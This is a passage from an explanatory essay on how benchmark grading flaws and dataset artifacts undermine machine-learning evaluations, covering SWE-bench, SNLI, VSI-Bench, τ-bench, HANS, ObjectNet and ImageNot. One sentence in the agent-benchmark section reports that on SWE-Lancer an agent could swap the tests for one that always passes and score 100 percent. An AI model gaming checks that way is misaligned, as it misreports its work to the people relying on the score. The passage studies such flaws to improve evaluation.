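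METR doesn't present its result as a limit on what the agents could do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the code. The sample is also small, covering only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and today's agents are more capable than the ones in the study.

OpenAI and METR found errors in opposite directions, and a benchmark score combines them. Let q be the share of a model's solutions that a maintainer would accept. Let a be the share of those acceptable solutions that pass the tests, and b the share of unacceptable solutions that pass. Then

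score = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a coding benchmark. It could get that score if 40 percent of its solutions are acceptable, and 75 percent of the acceptable solutions and 50 percent of the unacceptable ones pass the tests. It could also get it if 60 percent are acceptable, and the pass rates are 90 percent and 15 percent. If researchers collect a thousand new issues with the same kind of tests, the pass rates will stay about the same, and the model will again score about 60 percent in both cases.

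The maintainers' reviews help distinguish these cases. In the first case, half of the passing solutions are unacceptable, which matches what METR found, but in the second only a tenth are. Reviews of passing solutions can't be used to estimate a, however. That requires examining solutions that failed, or the tests themselves, as OpenAI did.

### Why renewing the questions doesn't renew the grading

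The grading rule is part of a benchmark's data-generating process, but a refreshed benchmark usually replaces only the questions so that people can compare new scores with old ones.

The other two benchmarks have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues graded both GSM8K and GSM1k with a program that compares the last number in the model's response with the right answer. They checked by hand whether the program missed correct answers because of unusual formatting, and found that this made no major difference. But a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets full credit on both sets.

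In the original SQuAD, every question has an answer in the paragraph, so a model never has to recognize that the text doesn't contain one. Miller and colleagues kept this rule for their new questions. SQuAD 2.0 had already added unanswerable questions in 2018, but it was a new version of the benchmark, and its scores were not comparable with the old ones.

Checking a grading rule doesn't require new questions. METR used tasks from the old benchmark, including any whose fixes the agents might have memorized, and graded the solutions a second way. Many of the solutions were unacceptable. Contamination is unlikely to explain this, because a memorized fix would be one that the project's maintainers had already merged.

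## Tests that use the benchmark's own questions

Researchers can often check a benchmark's questions as cheaply as METR checked SWE-bench Verified's grading, using only the examples it already contains.

A benchmark's own questions can't reveal a validity gap by themselves, so these tests add an assumption about the task, usually that some part of the input isn't enough to answer the question. For example, nobody should be able to say how many chairs are in a room without seeing it. If a model can do this for the rooms in a benchmark, the benchmark contains clues that don't belong to the task.

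Let Z be the part of the input that the model gets to see and Y the right answer. If Z really carries no information about Y, then P(Y = y | Z) = P(Y = y) for every answer y. No rule that uses only Z can then be right more often than

max P(Y = y),

the share of the most common answer. This is the *majority-class* rate. With three equally common answers and 10,000 test examples, it is 33.3 percent with a standard error of about half a point, so a score of 40 percent would already be conclusive.

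### The procedure

The model that Ferrer and colleagues suggested training on the silent parts of medical recordings is one example of a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
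4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

The researchers then compare the model's accuracy with the majority-class rate and look for the cues it used. They can also skip the training and give an existing language model the question with a part removed, such as the picture. This *blind test* is quicker, but it only shows what the model can already answer, so it can miss patterns that a model would learn by training on similar questions.

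### Half of a language problem

The best-known results come from *natural language inference*. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). SNLI, a benchmark from Stanford, has about 570,000 of these pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. MultiNLI used the same method with more varied texts, including fiction and telephone calls.

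In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test examples and 53.9 percent of MultiNLI's correctly. The majority-class baseline, which always chooses the most common label, scored 34.3 and 35.4 percent. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues got 69.0 percent on SNLI with a neural network. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On one of these it scored 86.6 percent, while the best published model, which used both premise and hypothesis, scored 80.6.

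Another of the ten datasets, ADD-1, shows why the majority class matters. It has only two possible answers, and always giving the more common one scores 85.3 percent, the same as the network.

Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to shortcuts workers used to write hypotheses quickly. To contradict a caption, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For neutral hypotheses they added details that the caption didn't mention, so these sentences tended to be longer. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this last habit, since their example of an entailment for "Two dogs are running through a field" was "There are animals outdoors."

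If researchers replicated SNLI, they would give new workers the same instructions and the same kind of captions, and the workers would probably take the same shortcuts. The hypothesis-only classifier would then do about as well on the new examples as on the old ones.

The assumption about what the hypothesis can reveal is open to dispute, because a model may judge a hypothesis from knowledge of the world, which Poliak and colleagues point out can be a legitimate part of understanding language. One hypothesis in their datasets is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and anyone who knows some biology would guess that the premise supports it. It is harder to defend a model's use of the fact that crowd workers tend to write "nobody" in contradictions as part of understanding language.

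### Training on the test set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set on which to train a partial-input baseline. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) use *cross-validation* instead. They split the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. They recommend that benchmark designers run this check before release.

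They tested benchmarks for models that handle both text and images. VSI-Bench asks about objects and distances in videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench asks about counts, positions and depth in pictures. Both generate most of their questions from templates. The table shows how Qwen2-7B, a small language model that never saw the pictures or videos, scored before and after this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gave to the right option. For questions with a numerical answer, close answers get partial credit.

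| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When a CV-Bench question asks whether books or another object is closer to the camera, the answer is the books in 60 of 64 cases. Dishwashers are nearly all about 90 centimeters tall, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without using the video. People also know roughly how big a dishwasher is, but a correct answer based on this knowledge does not show that a model can judge size from a video.

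MMStar is a useful control because its makers had removed questions that language models could answer without the picture. In the blind test, Qwen2-7B did about equally badly on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions, a difference that the blind test alone did not show.

MMMU, which asks questions from many academic subjects, has the opposite pattern. Training on its text hardly helped, although the gain is 5.4 points when counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities. Yet GPT-4o got 52.3 percent of MMMU's multiple-choice questions right without seeing the pictures. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from the model's original training. As evidence, they note that blind scores rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.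 But a larger model might also have memorized more of the test questions, and the blind test can't distinguish memory from knowledge.

### How a model can improve without looking

Patterns in the text matter most when developers train on similar questions. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms, then trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The table gives the model's scores on VSI-Bench with and without the video.

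| | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

A model that couldn't see the video improved almost as much as the one that could. The 20-point gain with video is therefore poor evidence that the model learned to see more, even though the scores with video alone would suggest that it had become much better at judging space. It may still have used the video, because it could have learned to see things that it could also have guessed.

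A replication would not have raised any doubt. The model had trained on other rooms, so it hadn't memorized the test, and it would probably have kept its gain on a new set of rooms with questions from the same templates.

### Putting a replication to use

A replication can't test validity by itself, but it can make a partial-input test more informative. Researchers can train a partial-input model on the old examples and score it on the new ones. If the model still beats the majority-class baseline, the cue it uses comes from the data-generating process. If it does well on held-out old examples but not on new ones, the cue was probably a quirk of the original collection.

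Suppose the majority-class rate is 35 percent in both sets. A question-only model trained on the old set gets 55 percent of held-out old questions right and 50 percent of the new ones. Its advantage splits into two parts:

55 − 35 = (55 − 50) + (50 − 35).

The last 15 points come from artifacts that both sets share and that any further replication is likely to repeat. The other 5 are specific to the old set.

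Held-out examples would be as good as new ones, with no quirks to find, if all the old examples were independent, but real examples often share a source. VSI-Bench has several questions about each room, so a model can learn about a room from one question and use that to answer another. To measure this effect, Brown and colleagues repeated their test with all the questions about a room in the same part of the data. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so nearly all of it came from patterns that hold across rooms. The score of a simpler model, which used hand-picked features of the questions, fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent, mostly because it got worse at guessing the order in which objects appear.

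MultiNLI allows this comparison because it has a second test set, with premises from kinds of text that are not in the training data. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got 52.3 percent right on this set, compared with 53.9 percent on the familiar kinds of text. The cues therefore depend little on the source of the premises, and probably come from the way workers wrote the hypotheses.

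A lower score on the new set can have other causes. The replicators may have changed the process slightly, for example by hiring workers who write more carefully, and so weakened an artifact that the original process would have reproduced. If they train on the new examples, the score may also be lower because there are too few of them. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) describes five newly collected inference datasets on which hypothesis-only models did little better than chance on average, but cautions that the training sets were small. Training on the larger set, usually the old one, is therefore better.

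A replication could also help explain GPT-4o's score on MMMU without the pictures. On newly written questions of the same kind, that score should stay about the same if the model knows the subjects and fall if it memorized MMMU's answers.

### Agents that do nothing

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks in several steps, and the simplest baseline for one ignores the input. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. An agent has to look up the rules, talk to a simulated customer, and change a database if the rules allow it. Some requests are deliberately impossible, like changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts these as solved if the database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing solves them.

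*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks, which make up 38 percent of the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent of the airline tasks. From that published score alone, its success rate on the other tasks could be anywhere from 0 percent, if all its passes were on impossible tasks, to 56 percent, if none were (35 percent divided by 62 percent).

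Agents should decline impossible requests, so removing the tasks that contain them would leave part of the job untested. The fault is in the scoring, which gives an agent that checked the rules and refused the same score as one that never started. New tasks of the same kind would have the same fault.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions that a benchmark for agents should meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and *outcome validity* means that the grading correctly detects whether the agent completed it. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100 percent without solving anything.

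By one count, an agent that does nothing passes only 6 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports 5 of 115, or about 4 percent.

Trivial rules can also do well on benchmarks where a model must find the step where an agent's attempt went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines 14 sets of such attempts. In one set of 34 failed airline tasks, a rule that looked only at a step's position could be right up to 88 percent of the time. Only about a third of those failures had a point after which the agent could no longer succeed. In the others, the step labeled by convention was usually the one where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chose the last step was nearly always right. When the researchers kept only failures with a verified turning point, position hardly helped.

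### Cues that are too simple for the job

Instead of hiding part of the input, researchers can give all of it to a model that is too simple to have the ability in question. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, did this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, causation and moral judgment. For each one, they trained a classifier on simple features of the text, mainly which words and pairs of words it contains. They measured its success with Cohen's kappa:

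κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

On nine of the 19 benchmarks, the best classifier had a kappa above 0.2, which is equivalent to an accuracy above 60 percent when there are two equally common answers. On two benchmarks, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning, kappas exceeded 0.6, equivalent to an accuracy above 80 percent under the same assumption.

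*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) uses 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random answers, one of which was picked at random as the right one. A model should score 25 percent. But when the researchers put the right answer in the same position in every question, including the five worked examples in the prompt, some models scored above 95 percent by copying the position. Scores fell sharply when the options had dashes instead of letters and the models had to write out the full answer. This test isolates the effect of format more completely than any other in this section, because the questions have no content that could help.

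### A fake-news benchmark without the news

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited the "Fake and Real News" corpus using several of these tests. The corpus contains 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters, labeled real, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, labeled fake. Classifiers routinely score above 98 percent on it. Verma found that a classifier that saw only each article's subject tag, such as "worldnews", got every article right, because the real and fake articles have no tags in common.

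Removing such obvious cues changed little. A simple classifier that saw only the title and text had an F1 score of 99.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged articles that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier flags). The word "Reuters" appeared in 99 percent of the real articles, and 19 percent of the test articles also appeared in the training set. After Verma removed the word and the duplicates, F1 was still 98.1.

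To find out what the classifier was using, Verma reduced the training data to 543 articles, and F1 was still 93.3. With the full training data but without the 1,000 most predictive words, F1 was 92.6. Those words included "said" and the days of the week for real articles, and "video" and "featured" for fake ones. The classifier had learned to recognize the house style of Reuters, the source of all the real articles. A model could not learn to tell truth from style using this corpus.

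Verma then changed how the corpus was split into training and test articles. Testing on later articles is close to a replication, since the articles are new but come from the same outlets. On later articles, the best simple classifier had an F1 of about 99, the same as on a random split, once the score was adjusted for the share of fake articles. Its F1 fell to 94.3 when the test articles had different subject tags from the training articles. DistilBERT, a more powerful language model, was slightly better than the simple classifier on the random split and on later articles, but fell to 68.9 on the new subjects. Just before that test, it had scored 99.95 on held-out articles with the old subject tags, so the usual check did not reveal the problem.

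Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. All the classifiers did worse than a rule that calls every statement real, which is right 56 percent of the time. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may explain part of this failure. Still, the failure fits the other results, and nothing in the audit suggests that the classifiers had learned to recognize false claims.

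### Whether models use the shortcut

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular model uses it, because a model given the whole input may have learned to do the task properly.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models rely on artifacts by dividing SNLI's test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, the best of three full models, got 93.4 percent of the easy examples right but only 72.7 percent of the hard ones. The team concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts, but the easy examples may be easier for other reasons. For example, a hypothesis with "nobody" in it may contradict its premise more plainly than most. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that several families of language models did somewhat better on questions their simple classifiers could predict,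 but called the evidence inconclusive for the same reason.

It is also tempting to subtract the shortcut's score from the model's and treat the remainder as real ability. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge agents' mistakes, explains that this difference combines two quantities:

model's accuracy − shortcut's accuracy = gains − losses.

Gains are the examples that only the model gets right, and losses are those that only the shortcut, here a hypothesis-only classifier, gets right. DIIN's overall accuracy was 86.5 percent, 19.5 points above the classifier's. Calculated from its easy and hard scores, DIIN's gains were about 24 percent of all examples and its losses about 4 percent. DIIN therefore got many examples right that it would have gotten wrong by following the classifier's cues, but we can't tell from this how it answered the other examples.

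To see whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the cue and check whether the model's answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) rewrote premises so that the right answer changed. A model trained on SNLI gave the new right answer about 73 percent of the time.

### Artifacts that the test misses

If a partial-input baseline fails, the benchmark may still have artifacts. Feng and colleagues proved this by building a version of SNLI with an artifact that no such baseline can find. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and the two together gave away the label:

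| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can get a perfect score without understanding either.

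Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only version of BERT got 70.1 percent right. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it got 74.6 percent, solving 15 percent of the examples it had previously missed. With the noun "camera", for instance, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras. They call this an artifact, since one noun looks useless to a person. It could also be a sensible guess about photographs. Whether it counts as a shortcut again depends on what the task is supposed to require.

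Low scores also depend on the baseline model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text-only model might learn more from MMMU than Qwen2-7B did. No text-only model can detect artifacts in the pictures.

### Removing the easy questions

Once researchers know which questions a partial-input model can answer, they may want to delete them. But the model gets some of them right by luck. Suppose Gururangan and colleagues' classifier knew the answer to a share c of SNLI's examples and guessed among three labels on the rest. Then

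c + (1 − c)/3 = 0.67,

so c is about 0.5. About a quarter of the "easy" examples would be lucky guesses with no cue in them at all.

Deleting examples can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues explain that if researchers removed every contradiction containing the word "no", nearly all the remaining sentences with "no" would be neutral or entailed, so the word would again help predict the label. Deletion would also remove sound examples, such as those that test whether a model knows that a dog is an animal.

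Brown and colleagues removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions with hand-written filters. The model they had trained on 10,000 similar questions then scored 32.0 without video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with video, down from 57.1. The difference between the two scores grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. When they instead removed the same number of questions at random, the difference stayed at 12.4 on average, so the increase depended on which questions they removed.

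The smaller test, however, has a different mix of questions. The filters removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate benchmark. Its scores are not comparable with the old ones, as is also true of scores under ImageNet's new labels. There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. When they used their language model and their simpler model separately to select questions for deletion, only 68 of the 1,132 questions selected were on both lists.

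## Tests that edit the inputs or collect data another way

Deleting the questions that a partial-input model can answer leaves a different mix of questions. Researchers can instead break the link between the artifact and the label by editing existing examples, as Srikanth and Rudinger did when they rewrote SNLI's premises, or by collecting new ones in a way that doesn't produce the artifact.

### Making the shortcut give the wrong answer

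Suppose a model correctly labels photographs of cows in fields, but it may be recognizing the grass rather than the cows. More photographs of the same kind can't show which it is recognizing, because the model would answer "cow" either way. A photograph of a cow on a beach helps distinguish the two explanations, and Geirhos and colleagues cite research in which networks failed on such pictures.

A test of this kind takes five steps:

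1. Name the rival explanation, in this case that the model relies on grass.
2. Make examples on which the rival explanation and the construct lead to different answers, such as cows on beaches.
3. Check that people still give the intended answer. If they can't find the cow either, the model's failure means little.
4. Add control edits that should change nothing, such as cutting a cow out of one field and pasting it into another.
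5. Run several models on every version and compare them.

The control edits matter because cutting and pasting can confuse a model whatever the background is. The evidence for the rival explanation is therefore

accuracy after the control edit − accuracy after the critical edit,

which is usually smaller than the total drop from the original test.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend choosing tests that most current models do poorly on. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but a test chosen because models fail it can't show how often they would fail in ordinary use.

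### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran the background test on ImageNet pictures, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They used software to cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another picture. That picture came from the same class in the control version and from a randomly chosen class in the critical version. The table shows the accuracy of two networks trained on ImageNet.

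| Pictures | ResNet-50 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 69.7% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 56.1% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by almost 20 points, but about 14 of those points were lost even when the new background suited the object. Only the remaining 6 points are evidence that the network relied on the kind of background. That remaining loss ranged from 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks in the study.

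Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the original pictures. The pictures with random backgrounds therefore contained enough information for higher accuracy, and the second network's errors on them were partly due to what it had learned from ImageNet.

Newer networks have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted other objects into the 1,137 empty scenes. They varied how closely the new object was related to the one that belonged there. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the two objects became less related, losing 9 to 19 points between the most closely related pairs and the least. This figure excludes the drop from original photographs to edited ones,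 and the decline remained after they adjusted for the size and position of the object.

The models still relied mainly on the objects. Six representative models lost only about 12 to 16 points of accuracy when the object was placed on a plain background. But when the object was removed altogether, they named it correctly 13.3 percent of the time on average, far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

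On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy rose instead of falling as the object became less related to the scene. Bersch and colleagues measured relatedness by the similarity between classes inside trained image classifiers, and the curve had a different shape when they used distances in WordNet instead. The 35 models include standard image classifiers and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, so the experiment doesn't show how much today's general-purpose chatbots depend on backgrounds.

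People use backgrounds too, and recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings. A model's use of backgrounds is a problem only if the claim also covers objects in unusual surroundings, such as cows on beaches.

### Small edits that change the right answer

The background test changes the suspected cue but keeps the right answer the same. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead changed each example just enough to make a different answer correct. One of their examples states that an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events.

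The edit leaves most of the wording unchanged, so any artifact in that wording remains. A model that relies on the artifact will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. The original example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every version right. On pairs with opposite answers, a model that always gives both versions the same answer has 50 percent accuracy and zero consistency.

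Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets. Experts, usually including the dataset's own makers, wrote the edits without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a leading model scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the contrast set, with a consistency of 39.0 percent. BERT's score dropped less on film reviews, which the model has to classify by whether the reviewer liked the film. It scored 93.8 on the original test and 84.2 on the contrast set, with a consistency of 77.8 percent.

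A model may score lower on edited questions because they are harder. To check, the researchers answered questions from four of the datasets themselves, and nobody answered questions they had edited. They did almost equally well on the original and edited film reviews. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a passage refers to, they scored 6.8 points lower on the edited questions, and the model scored 15.1 points lower. Harder questions could therefore explain nearly half of the model's drop.

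DROP wasn't one of the four, although it had the largest fall in score. Some of its edits added reasoning steps, but these can't be the main reason for the low score. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events.

Gardner and colleagues distinguish their contrast sets from the replications of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, and explain that newly collected data would contain similar biases. They also warn that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit. Their scores come from models from 2020 or earlier, so they don't show what current models can do.

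### Questions built against a known rule

When researchers suspect a particular shortcut, they can write questions on which it gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for natural language inference. The researchers suspected that models assume a premise entails any sentence made up of its words. Under that rule, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" both entail "The actor paid the judge", but only the first actually does.

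Training on MultiNLI does little to correct this rule, since 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. Counterexamples are scarce across several kinds of text, so McCoy and colleagues expect them to be scarce in any dataset that crowd workers write in the same way. A replication of MultiNLI would probably reward the same rule.

Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rule, or a narrower version of it, is right for only half of them. Two controls exclude simpler explanations for a failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of the verbs it appears with, so a model can't answer by judging which event is more likely. Every verb also appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the constructions the test uses.

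Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rule was right. When the rule was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, although guessing would give 50 percent. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary drop in accuracy, because a model guessing at random would not score so far below chance. However, any rule that answers "entailment" to all these sentences would produce the same scores, and word overlap is only the most likely one. BERT didn't follow the word-overlap rule strictly. It got 39 percent right when the hypothesis rearranged two people joined by "and", but none when the subject and object had changed places. BERT dates from 2018, so this result is also historical.

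### X-rays from another hospital

Researchers can also test a model on data from another source, where an artifact may no longer predict the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured its performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana.

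Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2 percent of NIH's, so a network could do well by recognizing where an X-ray came from. Another network that the researchers trained for this purpose identified the institution more than 99.9 percent of the time. Consider a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let p be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other X-rays that do. If ties count half, then

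AUC = (1 + p − q) / 2.

The numbers of X-rays give p = 0.915 and q = 0.201, so a rule that ignores the lungs has an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set, which is higher than the network's AUC in Indiana. When they tested the network on each institution separately, where knowing the source doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The drop in Indiana could have other causes. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the AUC is uncertain, with a range of 0.745 to 0.885. People also labeled the Indiana X-rays from the written reports, whereas software labeled the others. A second experiment is more convincing, because the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the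 two institutions. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the AUC rose on new X-rays from those institutions but not on those from Indiana.

### Photographs taken to order

A new source removes an artifact only if the artifact came from the old one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of research on shortcuts, distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. If a dataset's pictures of waterbirds all carry one photographer's signature, pictures by other photographers will solve the problem. But waterbirds spend much of their time on water, so even a random sample of bird photographs would link them to watery backgrounds, and researchers have to intervene to break that link.

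Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, intervened by asking people to photograph household objects in ways they wouldn't normally choose. A phone app told each worker which of four rooms to put the object in, which of 50 ways to turn it, and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app chose these at random, so in principle

P(room | object) = P(room),

and the same holds for rotation and angle. A model can't tell from a bathroom that the object is a towel if chairs appear in bathrooms just as often.

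ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 points less accurate than on ImageNet. The same generation of networks lost only 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Networks that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on ObjectNet.

Not all of this drop reflects reliance on familiar rooms and poses. Barbu and colleagues say that a small percentage of the pictures are hard for people too, and they told their checkers to be lenient to avoid keeping only easy pictures. Some correlations also remain. Certain objects usually have the same color, some are more likely to be in someone's hand, and some are harder to turn than others. But most objects are near the center of the picture with little in front of them, which should make the test easier.

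### Choosing pictures without looking at them

ImageNet's makers had asked people to look at each picture before accepting it. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, left this step out. They searched LAION, a set of 400 million captioned web images, for ImageNet's classes. They kept a picture if its caption contained the class name and was close enough in meaning to the class's WordNet definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures from 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet.

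Shirali and Hardt explain the drop by how the pictures were chosen. If the choice depends only on the caption, then

P(picture | caption, chosen) = P(picture | caption),

so choosing can't favor some pictures over others with the same caption. Annotators who see the pictures can favor typical ones, such as an uncluttered side view of a dog. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and models did worse in the classes where the difference was larger.

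ImageNetV2 supports this explanation. Of its three versions, the one with the lowest annotator agreement was the most similar to LAIONet. Even that version contains only pictures that annotators had seen and approved, so the replication still favored typical pictures.

Captions can also mention things that the picture doesn't show, which could make labels wrong and lower every model's score. As evidence against this, Shirali and Hardt report that CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 percent between the two datasets. But CLIP isn't an independent check, because LAION's makers had already used it to discard pictures that didn't seem to match their captions. Having people check the labels would give better evidence.

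### ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) moved even further from ImageNet. They kept its size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures per class, but chose classes that ImageNet doesn't have. They selected the pictures from a larger version of LAION by comparing captions with class definitions, and nobody checked the labels.

They then asked whether ImageNot would have led researchers to prefer the same network designs as ImageNet did. They trained well-known designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, on ImageNot and tested them on held-out ImageNot pictures. For ImageNet, they used published versions of the same designs.

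Someone who knows the expected ranking could keep adjusting the training until that ranking appears. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt fixed the rules in advance. They could change only the learning rate, its schedule and one other setting. They tried the same values for every design and gave each design the same number of training runs. They could add new values only if a design failed to train at all.

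The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. The best design scored about 50 percent on the new dataset and about 85 percent on ImageNet, but the relation between the two sets of scores was almost a straight line (an adjusted R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

### Whether a stable ranking is enough

If such different datasets produce the same ranking, it may seem unimportant whether either one measures object recognition accurately. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that the main purpose of a benchmark is to show which methods are better, and that exact accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does so. They imagine two identical benchmarks, each with a different share of random labels. If a share r of the labels is random and there are K classes, a model with accuracy a will score

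(1 − r)a + r/K.

With 1,000 classes and 40 percent random labels, two models that would have scored 85 and 75 percent score about 51 and 45 percent instead. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still scores higher. Researchers who used ImageNet to choose between network designs could therefore make the right choices despite its faulty labels, and ImageNot is good evidence that they did.

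The argument works for random errors because they affect all models in the same proportion, but an artifact affects some models more than others. In the star-and-moon example, the model that classified by location came first on the benchmark and last on pictures with random locations.

ImageNot also compares methods, not finished models. Salaudeen and Hardt trained a new ResNet-152 from scratch on ImageNot, and they didn't test the published, ImageNet-trained one on ImageNot's pictures. The ranking could stay the same even if each network relied on the backgrounds in its own training data, so the result isn't evidence that a particular network trained on ImageNet can recognize a cow on a beach. Comparisons of today's chatbots are usually between finished models with different training data. A finished model's rank can change considerably, as XLNet's did when Miller and colleagues tested models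 on newspaper articles instead of Wikipedia.

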